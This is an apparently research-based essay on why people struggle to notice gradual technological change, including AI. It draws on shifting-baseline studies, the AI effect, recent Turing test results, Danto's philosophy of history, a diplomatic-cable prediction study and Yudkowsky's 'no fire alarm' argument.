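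A short-term bet on the economy won't settle whether AI will transform it, because large changes could come after the bet ends. Early in 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the American economy would stay basically normal until February 2029, with unemployment below 18 percent and no broad occupation losing half its jobs. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling gave him about a 60 percent chance of winning, setting aside a worry about how narrowly deBoer had defined an occupation. But Kling expected many or all of deBoer's benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years.

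Even a moderate acceleration would change what people noticed. If AI cut the time reorganised work takes to spread from 10 to 90 percent of firms from thirty years to ten, adoption would rise by about 11 percentage points in the fastest year. During that year, someone with a hundred friends at different firms would hear about once a month that a friend's job had changed.

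## How people's sense of what is normal moves with the change

Slow adoption keeps each year's change small. People can also overlook a large change because they compare the present with the last few years rather than with the world before the change began. This moving standard of what is normal is called a shifting baseline. Some of the best evidence of how fast a baseline can move comes from Americans' tweets about the weather.

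### What two billion tweets showed about the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as about weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

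The study measured how "remarkable" a week's temperature was in a county by counting the weather tweets posted there that week. It compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year from 1981 to 1990. The statistical model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the season, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties. The study then estimated how the response to a week's temperature depended on the county's temperatures in each of the previous 15 years.

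People tweeted more about a temperature when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect wore off. In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3°C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five years of such cold. The amount of comment depended on temperatures from two to eight years earlier, and most strongly on those from two to four years earlier. Comment on humid heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

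Moore and her colleagues also looked at the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score words as positive or negative. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks both made the tone more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. In UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore said that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it."

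When people stop remarking on something, they may have adapted to it, or they may only have stopped being surprised by it. The tweets suggest that people stopped being surprised without adapting much. The same doubt applies to the diaries and newspapers that historians of technology rely on.

The researchers then applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a future with very high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter by 2100 than it was in 1981–2010, but temperatures stay only slightly above the moving baseline, and people would find the weather cooler than they expected in an average of 26 percent of years.

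The tweets cover less than three years, so the study could not follow the same people as they got used to a warmer or colder decade. Instead, it inferred the adjustment by comparing places and seasons with different recent histories. The study also concerns average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. That would fit the history of inventions, where danger repeatedly brought public attention back.

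### What carries over to technology

People probably judge technology by recent experience too, and they can stop mentioning a machine while it still affects them. A handloom weaver who had stopped complaining about power looms by 1830 had not necessarily accepted them.

The figure of two to eight years is much less likely to apply to AI. People judge a cold week in March against earlier Marches, which come only once a year, so a new sense of normal takes several years to form. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can make hundreds of comparisons in a year, so people may get used to a new AI model within months or even weeks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has remarked on how quickly people adjust.

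People can also do more about technology than about the weather. A family that has made the telephone part of its daily life has adapted to it, as well as ceasing to be surprised by it. Temperature is also a single quantity that rises and falls, whereas new technologies bring new kinds of experience. People had no earlier level of video calling to compare the first video call with.

The study found that an unwelcome effect on mood persisted, but it didn't test whether a welcome one would. People who have stopped marvelling at anaesthetics still benefit from them, but that doesn't mean they are any happier from day to day.

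### The arithmetic of felt change

The baseline in the weather study was a weighted average of past temperatures. The same idea gives a simple model of how large any change feels:

felt change = x(t) − [w₁x(t−1) + w₂x(t−2) + … + wₙx(t−n)]

Here x(t) is the present level of something, such as income or the speed of computers, and x(t−1) is its level a year ago. The weights w₁ to wₙ describe how much each past year counts towards a person's sense of normal, and they add up to 1.

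Suppose the level rises by the same amount, b, every year. The level k years ago was then lower by k × b, and the formula reduces to

felt change = b × (w₁ + 2w₂ + … + nwₙ)

The part in brackets is the average age of the memories that make up the baseline. If the past five years count equally, that average is 3, so the present always feels three years' worth of progress above normal. This gap doesn't depend on the date or the total progress so far, so after a century of such change, people would feel no more of it than they did after the first five years.

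Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor, g, every year. In this case the ratio of the present to the baseline stays constant:

present ÷ normal = 1 ÷ (w₁/g + w₂/g² + … + wₙ/gⁿ)

At 2 percent growth a year, the levels of the past five years were about 98, 96, 94, 92 and 91 percent of the present level. Their average is about 94 percent, so the present is about 6 percent above normal. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates and for people with a longer memory. The slowest rate in the table is close to Britain's growth per head during much of the Industrial Revolution.

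| Growth per year | Present compared with the average of the past 5 years | Present compared with the average of the past 20 years | Actual growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% higher | 4% higher | 8% |
| 2% | 6% higher | 22% higher | 49% |
| 30% | 2 times | 6 times | 190 times |
| Doubling | 5 times | 20 times | About a million times |
| Eightfold | 35 times | 140 times | About a billion billion times |

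How well people absorb a change therefore depends on how fast it happens relative to how far back their memory reaches. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would be 190 times as large after twenty years, but to people with a five-year memory it would never seem much more than twice its normal size. To people with a twenty-year memory, it would seem six times its normal size.

The model also implies that people feel an acceleration most while it is happening. If growth has been 2 percent for a long time and suddenly rises to 30 percent, the present goes from 6 percent above normal to 35 percent above it in the first year and 63 percent in the second. By the fifth year it is about twice normal, and it stays there as long as growth holds at 30 percent. People who lived through such a shift might remember a few strange years followed by a long period that felt steady, even though most of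 the growth came in the steady period.

This assumes that people respond to ratios. Under exponential growth, the absolute gap between the present level and the level people consider normal keeps growing, so if people respond to amounts instead, steady growth should feel more and more dramatic. Ratios are the better guide for many kinds of perception. An extra candle is obvious in a room lit by one candle and hard to notice in a room lit by a hundred. Economists also usually find that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But ratios don't explain every reaction, since a person who loses a job feels the loss regardless of how fast the economy was growing last year.

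We also can't tell from the formula how large a felt change has to be before it seems like a break. Being at twice normal could be exhilarating or unbearable, and the weather study has nothing comparable.

### Why the singularity always seems near

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, reached a similar conclusion from charts of technological progress. Ray Kurzweil and others had plotted this progress as a curve that stays nearly flat for most of history and then shoots up around the present day. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, Kelly argued that an exponential curve looks like this wherever the chart stops. If someone extends it by ten years and shrinks the vertical scale to fit, the part that looked like a cliff becomes flat, and a new cliff appears at the right-hand edge. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in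 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then.

The "knee" of an exponential curve is the place where it seems to bend upwards. *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post by someone who had just started Kurzweil's book, quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that the knee always seems to lie in the recent past. If the curve is plotted again five years later, the knee will have moved forward by five years.

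Kelly's charts and the formula both rely on the fact that, under exponential growth, the recent past looks the same from every point when measured relative to the present. But Kelly also assumed that progress has always been exponential, and the evidence on incomes doesn't support that. Income per head in Britain barely grew for centuries before growth picked up, so a chart of incomes drawn in 1600 would have looked flat throughout.

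His argument also fails if growth keeps speeding up. A quantity might, for example, grow in inverse proportion to the time remaining before some date, doubling whenever the time left halves. With fifty years to go, its current value would be 6 percent above its average over the past five years, the same as under 2 percent annual growth. With five years to go, it would be 1.5 times that average, and with one year to go, 3.4 times. People living through this would feel the change more strongly every year, and the approaching date would be real and the same for everyone. No actual quantity could follow this curve all the way to that date, but one might follow it long enough for his argument to fail.

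In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and said he had never meant a point where anything becomes infinite. This answers Kelly's complaint about infinity, but perhaps not the claim in Kelly's title that the singularity is always near. Unlike a black hole's horizon, which has a definite location, the limit of what people can foresee moves forward as they do, so it could always seem near.

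Kelly went further, claiming that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it at all. He told a story about cavemen at a campfire, one of whom suddenly realises that they are all talking, while the others assume he has been drinking. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem "ordinary and not discontinuous". This doesn't follow from the shape of an exponential curve, and he supports it mostly with analogies, such as what a single neuron would notice as a brain grew around it. People did notice railways and the atomic bomb. Kelly could reply that those were new machines rather than new levels of organisation like language, but his best example can't be checked because nobody left a record of acquiring language.

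### People born after the change

The formula describes one person's memory, but memory of earlier conditions also fades from a society as people die and others are born. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this effect in his own profession and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists, he wrote, took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measured later losses from there. The next generation started from the depleted stocks. Over several generations a sea could lose most of its fish while every scientist recorded only a moderate decline.

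He offered it as an observation in a short essay, but later researchers found evidence for it. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California and published the results in 2005. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many species that had once been abundant but had become scarce, and four times as many fishing grounds. The young fishers named fewer because they had never seen the fish, not because they had forgotten them.

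If the weather study is any guide, a person's sense of what is normal can reset within a few years, long before much of the population has been replaced. But a woman of seventy who no longer finds the internet remarkable can still describe, if asked, how she found a plumber or a train time in 1985. After her generation dies, such accounts will survive only in documents. The median American is about 39, so around half the population had not been born in 1985.

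The novelist Douglas Adams joked that how people react to a technology depends on their age when it appears, in a passage that Hawley (2019) quotes in full in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Adams, anything that exists when you are born is normal. Anything invented when you are between fifteen and thirty-five is exciting, and you might make a career of it. Anything invented after that is against the natural order, until it has been around for about ten years and turns out to be all right.

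Adams's rule adds to the formula by making the response to a new technology depend on age as well as speed. It also predicts that each invention will open a generation gap that closes after about a decade. The rule is a joke, not evidence, and it has exceptions, such as the engineer John Lienhard, who felt the novelty of the modern world more keenly than his father had. But the part about birth is hard to dispute. A child born in 2023 will know only from other people what the world was like before machines could hold conversations.

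### The AI effect

People can also lose sight of a change by redefining it. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a capability "intelligence" once machines have it. Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, write that people no longer regard a technology as AI once it solves a problem and its solution becomes common. Hawley's main example is speech recognition. Many people once counted it as AI, but after phones and smart speakers did it well, they saw it as just a way to dictate a message.

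Hawley traces this to a definition he describes as near folklore: AI is whatever computers do that we used to think only humans could do. Under that definition, every success removes something from the category, because people then know that a computer can do it. He notes that the category can also grow. Fitting a curve to data is a centuries-old technique that few people used to call AI, but researchers have relabelled it to benefit from the excitement.

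The AI effect is a change in what people call AI, and their feelings may not change with it. Someone can insist that a chatbot is "just statistics" and still be unnerved by it, or call a spam filter AI and find it dull. When someone's baseline shifts, by contrast, they use the same words as before but are less impressed.

A new definition can also be a reasonable response to new knowledge. Before 1997, many people assumed a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue then beat Garry Kasparov mainly by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. People could fairly conclude that chess was a worse test of general intelligence than they had thought.

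Surveys show that many people use AI without recognising it. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 11,000 American adults to pick out the uses of AI from lists of everyday technologies. Only 30 percent got all six questions right, and just 51 percent knew that an email service uses AI to identify spam. In a late 2024 survey by Gallup and Telescope, 99 percent of Americans had used at least one of six common types of product containing AI in the past week, including navigation apps and streaming services. Nearly two-thirds did not realise they had used AI.

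These results are consistent with the AI effect but don't demonstrate it. To do that, a survey would have to find people who once thought of spam filters as AI and later stopped. Most people probably never considered whether spam filters were AI, since companies rarely explain how the filters work. The surveys are better evidence that people cannot report on changes made by a technology they don't know is there.

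Changes in vocabulary might offer a better test. Leppänen and colleagues studied 56,878 essays from an online course on the ethics of AI, written between late 2020 and late 2024. They compared essays from before ChatGPT's release with those from at least a year after it. In the later essays, "classification" was a quarter as common and "natural language processing" was more than five times as common. Students may have come to associate AI more with using language than with sorting data. But "delve", a word chatbots use often, also became about ten times as common. Chatbots probably wrote parts of many of the essays, so the essays are a poor record of how students' own ideas changed.

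### The Turing test

For decades the best-known milestone in AI was the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. If the judge cannot reliably tell, the machine passes.

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that machines had passed the test. Their participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a human and one with an AI system, and then said which was human. The full data cover 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

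Some of the AI systems received only background information and a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a "persona" to imitate, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that judges could spot an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human.

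| AI system | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a human would score about 50 percent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Turing's own forecast set a lower bar, that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. Judges were right 64 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so that version also met his forecast on the combined figures, though it narrowly missed among the students.

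*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds 396 games lasting fifteen minutes each, which gave judges more time. These games used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Even in these longer games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

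Some people treated GPT-4.5's 73 percent result on the Turing test as a landmark. Discover Magazine's *ChatGPT4.5 Crosses The Turing Test Threshold* said no machine had convincingly passed "until now". Four academics at the university behind the study argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived, and a university article by Johnson presented their argument alongside the result. Others were unimpressed. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* described the test as long outdated because it measures imitation instead of intelligence. When the journal version of the study appeared, *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) also called the test somewhat antiquated.

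Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test had started as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". This is close to a textbook case of the AI effect, since he described the test as increasingly measuring something other than intelligence soon after a machine passed it.

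But Bergen had reasons from the experiment itself. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. The successful persona also made the machine look less capable, with typing errors and very short answers. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review comparing brains with artificial neural networks, had suggested that people might recognize ChatGPT as a machine because it replied too fast and made too few mistakes. A test that a machine passes by looking less capable probably doesn't measure intelligence very well.

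Some of the criticism of the Turing test came before any machine had passed it. Philosophers had objected for decades that imitation does not prove understanding, and others had called the test too easy because human judges are easily fooled. In 2025 it became easy to agree with them, because whether a machine could pass was no longer an open question.

Passing the Turing test also had less impact because it had no single date. Anyone following the news could have read at least three times that a machine had passed. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy had passed after it fooled a third of the judges. In a 2024 version of the test with one conversation at a time, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time. The result of the stricter test appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in a journal in May 2026.

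Judges' expectations will also keep moving. Cameron Jones, the study's other researcher, said the test changes over time because it depends on what people assume about machines and each other. He agreed with the writer Brian Christian that humans could return the next year and do better. Judges who have read thousands of chatbot messages may learn new ways to recognize them, and a machine could then score lower without becoming less capable.

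Turing expected the use of words to change in the opposite direction. In the same paper he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Many people now say a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for its answer, but still argue about whether it really thinks.

### Making gradual change visible again

If people overlook gradual change because their baseline moves, they might notice the same change when it is shown in a different form. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this for climate change in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures, which rose unevenly over the decades. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs reflected the same warming trend.

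People who saw the either-or graph of the lake thought climate change had affected the town more, rating the effect at about 7.5 on a ten-point scale, on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The main experiments had 799 participants, and further experiments found the same effect. Follow-up tests suggested that this happened because people looking at the either-or graph tended to see a point where the winters had suddenly changed. The researchers called this an illusion, since the underlying warming had no such point.

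The difference is moderate, and it concerns how people rate a graph, not how they feel in their own lives. But a resident who skated on the lake as a child may react similarly, because it is easier to remember that the lake used to freeze than to remember the average temperature forty years ago. The either-or form (frozen or not) gives people a point of comparison that does not shift with recent experience.

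AI progress can also be presented either way. A rising test score looks gradual, while a list of tasks that machines have learned to do in the past year looks like a series of sudden breaks, even if both describe the same progress. But most AI milestones are harder to judge than whether a lake has frozen, because people may disagree about whether a milestone has been reached or change its definition afterwards.

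## Whether a turning point can be recognised while it happens

Technological turning points are hard to recognise while they happen, because whether something is a turning point depends partly on what happens afterwards. Similarly, the residents of a lakeside town can see that their lake has not frozen this winter, but they need several more winters to learn whether this was the year the ice stopped coming or just a mild year.

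### Danto's ideal chronicler

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and immediately writes it all down. The chronicler also knows the whole of the past, but nothing about the future.

In May 1618 a group of Protestant nobles threw two of the emperor's governors and a secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. The ideal chronicler would have recorded the fall and the motives of everyone in the room, but could not have written that the Thirty Years War began that day, because nobody could know how long the fighting would last. Danto called such statements narrative sentences. They describe one event by referring to a later one, and historians can hardly write without them. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on the argument, gives another of his examples, the birth of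 Isaac Newton, which the chronicler would have recorded like any other.

*Danto's Dialectic* reads Danto as arguing that the conditions sceptics see as barriers to historical knowledge are the ones that make it possible. Historians can say what an event began because they come after it.

Danto's argument applies to inventions as well as wars. When Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, the chronicler could have counted the lamps but could not have written that electrified factories would follow. The late naming of the Industrial Revolution also fits his argument.

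The argument rules out certainty, but not good guesses. A well-informed person in 1618 could have said that a religious war was likely and might spread. Events also differ in how much their importance depends on what happens later. By the evening of 6 August 1945 a single bomb had destroyed a city, and people didn't need to foresee the Cold War to think that this mattered. The Wright brothers' flights in 1903, by contrast, had no such immediate effect.

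The storming of the Bastille in July 1789 falls between the two. Duncan Watts, a social scientist who later tested Danto's idea, told Das, in *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, that its full significance became apparent only months or years later. But according to the paper Watts co-wrote, people saw it within days as a legitimate act of popular revolution, which may already have seemed historic.

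*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why a contemporary might miss an event's significance. Sometimes there is no fact to know yet. When an animal population splits in two, biologists may have to wait many generations to learn whether the split produced a new species. In other cases the evidence is visible, but the observer lacks the idea needed to make sense of it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and never noticed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left around them, although Darwin later wrote that the evidence was plain.

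Ricardo's mistake about coal was mostly like Darwin's, since the coal was in plain view but he lacked the concept of energy. More thought might have helped him, but it would not have let the chronicler in Prague predict how long the war would last.

The paper concludes that Danto's point has little practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems right for historians, who can wait, but less so for a government that has to decide what to do about a technology before its effects appear.

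### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument leaves open how well people in practice guess which events will prove important. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Predicting history* with 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as travel schedules. Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of them, about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published record of its foreign policy.

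The researchers needed to know how important each cable had seemed when its author sent it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 labels that hinted at this. A computer then scored every cable by adding up the weights of its labels. A secret classification raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state. Labels for routine administration lowered it.

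To turn the scores into predictions, the researchers set a cut-off and treated every cable above it as a forecast that historians would choose it. Two measures describe how well such forecasts do:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of the forecasts that came true. Recall is the share of the chosen cables that the forecasts caught. Someone who calls every cable historic has perfect recall and terrible precision, so the researchers combined the two in a measure called F1:

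F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a forecaster cannot get a good score by doing well on only one. The researchers calculated it for samples with different numbers of ordinary cables, using the cut-off that gave the best result for each sample. The last column of the table shows the score from calling every cable historic.

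| Ordinary cables for each chosen one | F1 of the contemporary ratings | F1 from calling every cable historic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (all cables) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The task got harder from one row to the next, but the ratings did not get worse. When nearly all events are unimportant, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an observer spots 80 of every 100 historic events and wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones. With 100 of each, she has 80 hits and 5 false alarms, and her precision is 94 percent. With 100 historic events and 113,200 ordinary ones, the same judgement gives her 80 hits and 5,660 false alarms, and her precision is 1.4 percent.

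The researchers also built a machine-learning model as a stand-in for the ideal chronicler. It could use all the labels and the full text of each cable, sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables of 1973–78 to recognise the kinds that historians had later chosen, then tested whether it could pick out the 168 chosen cables among the 321,654 from 1979.

| Cables of 1979 | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
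|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary ratings | 17 | 753 | 151 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Machine-learning model | 27 | 173 | 141 | 13.5% | 16% |

Most of the cables picked by either method were false alarms, about 98 percent for the ratings and more than 86 percent for the model. But 770 cables drawn at random would have contained fewer than one of the chosen cables on average, and the 770 rated as historic contained 17, so contemporaries had some ability to recognise which cables were historic.

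The model's errors show what kinds of significance are hard to foresee. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable about the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians later chose the cable because it marked a moment in the history of gay rights, a subject that hardly appeared elsewhere in the selection. The model did better with a cable headed "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", which it ranked in the top 0.03 percent because of its topic, even though the cable carried no urgent markings.

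Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, blamed the false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present". He noted that sports fans are always saying that something is one for the history books.

Diplomats marked cables secret to protect a source or get a quick reply, and had no reason to consider what historians would later find important. The false alarms may therefore partly reflect the difference between urgency and lasting importance, rather than poor forecasting.

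Selection by historians is also an imperfect measure of importance. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it relied on the judgement of a few people. Those historians had limited space and probably did not read all two million cables. They might have printed only one of several cables about the same negotiations. The researchers checked the model's 173 false alarms by hand and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its hits. If those count as correct, 110 of its 200 picks were on important subjects. Eight of the ten cables that contemporaries rated highest also concerned major events, such as the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

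This matters for technology because people mostly want to know whether a whole subject, such as railways or AI, is important, and seldom need to pick out the decisive document. A cable is also rated on the day it is sent, while a technology spreads over years, during which people can revise their views many times. The study is therefore better evidence about single announcements than about long processes. It gives good reason to doubt claims that this week's AI model is historic, but much less reason to doubt that AI as a whole will turn out to matter.

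### Hindsight and famous quotations

Once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to remember not knowing, which is called hindsight bias. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

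In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that technological change is easier to recognise in hindsight. Readers of history already know which signs to look for and give each a single meaning. People at the time saw the same signs among many others, while enthusiasts announced great changes and sober scientists dismissed them, much as both had done for decades. He says people usually have no idea what is coming even three months beforehand.

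He supports this with some well-known misjudgements. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

These accounts are true as far as anyone knows, but people repeat them because they make good stories. Wright told his in a 1908 speech, when he was famous and could joke about his failed prediction. If he had said the same thing in 1901 and then given up, nobody would quote it. Fermi's remark was also less foolish than it sounds, since he was allowing a 10 percent chance that a chain reaction would work.

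Lists of bad predictions also leave out the people who foresaw more. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech in 1933, took it as a challenge, and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent on it the following year.

Remembering only the forecasts that came true makes people in the past seem more perceptive than they were. Macaulay's essay of 1830 looks remarkable because Britain in 1930 roughly matched its forecast. Other writers of his day made confident forecasts that failed, and few people now have reason to reprint them. There are plenty of quotations to support either the claim that contemporaries always recognise great changes or the claim that they never do.

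A fair test would need to include all the forecasts from some period, even the dull ones. The cable study's great strength is that it scored every surviving cable, including the forgotten ones.

### The smoke-filled room

People who privately suspect that something important is happening may still not act on it in public. The best-known evidence is *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which Latané and Darley let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire.

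Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

If three people each have a 75 percent chance of reporting smoke and ignore one another, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2 percent. All eight groups should therefore have reported the smoke, but only three did. Although eight groups is a small sample, the gap is very large.

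Students who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides some unease, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment, since people don't want to be seen panicking over what might only be steam. But embarrassment is a poor fit for another experiment by the same two psychologists. In Darley and Latané (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, participants overheard someone in another room having what sounded like an epileptic seizure. They were slower to get help if they believed that others could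 hear it too, even though those others couldn't see them. Darley and Latané thought that people feel less responsible when someone else might act.

This could make a large technological change seem ordinary. Someone on a train who reads an alarming article about AI might look up, see everyone else reading quietly, and feel less alarmed. Diaries, polls and newspapers would then record calm that people had partly picked up from each other.

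The experiment lasted only minutes, though, and its participants were strangers. People living through technological change have years to talk to friends and look for more evidence. The calm groups were also right in a sense, because there was no fire.

### Yudkowsky's argument that AGI has no fire alarm

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit through the smoke get up when the alarm rings. He thinks this is because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

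Yudkowsky argues that nothing will play this role for AGI. There may be many signs that it is close, but people will always be able to dispute them. This is partly because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first, such as chess, tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, which some people had expected to happen only shortly before AGI. Yudkowsky took that result more seriously because AlphaGo used fairly general methods, but he admitted that nobody, including him, knew what it implied about when AGI would arrive.

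He also thinks experts judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Frontier research always feels hard, because researchers are paid to work on the hard parts. Not seeing how to build AGI feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the best-informed group in the world knows, and most experts do not have that knowledge.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result came unexpectedly close to that score. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the coming decades was not based on a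 worked-out view of the next two years.

He also cites a survey in which AI researchers put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group, asked about fully automating every occupation, gave a figure of 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers were saying what sounded respectable. But a commenter on his essay at LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that the second group had first given dates for a series of particular jobs. Wanting each answer to be later than the last might explain much of the difference.

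Another commenter there gave a simpler version of the timing problem, in which someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. This takes 20 rolls on average. After fifty rolls without a 1, the expected wait is still 20 more rolls, as it is just before the roll that ends the game. The chance of a 1 in the next five rolls is always about 23 percent. Someone who understands the die perfectly will therefore give the same forecast before the last roll as before the first, without having made a mistake.

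How well this fits AI depends on whether progress comes from unpredictable insights or from steps that people can count. If AGI needs one more idea that nobody has had yet, forecasters are in the same position as the person with the die. If it mainly needs more computing power and better training, people could see a turning point approaching, even if they disagreed about the exact year.

Yudkowsky's prediction about milestones has held up well so far. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that machines have now played chess and Go, created art, driven cars and passed a Turing test, and that few people took any of these as a sign of imminent AGI. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a milestone that might have served as an alarm if everyone had agreed on it beforehand. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 and the arguments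 continued, as they did after AI executives' warnings in 2026.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She agrees that social pressure can suppress caution, and she does not predict a fire alarm for AGI. But she doubts that people need one, because even real fire alarms do not work the way he describes.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. A fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who says that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarm, but thought they had time to finish eating. She suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving someone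 in authority a reason to order everyone out.

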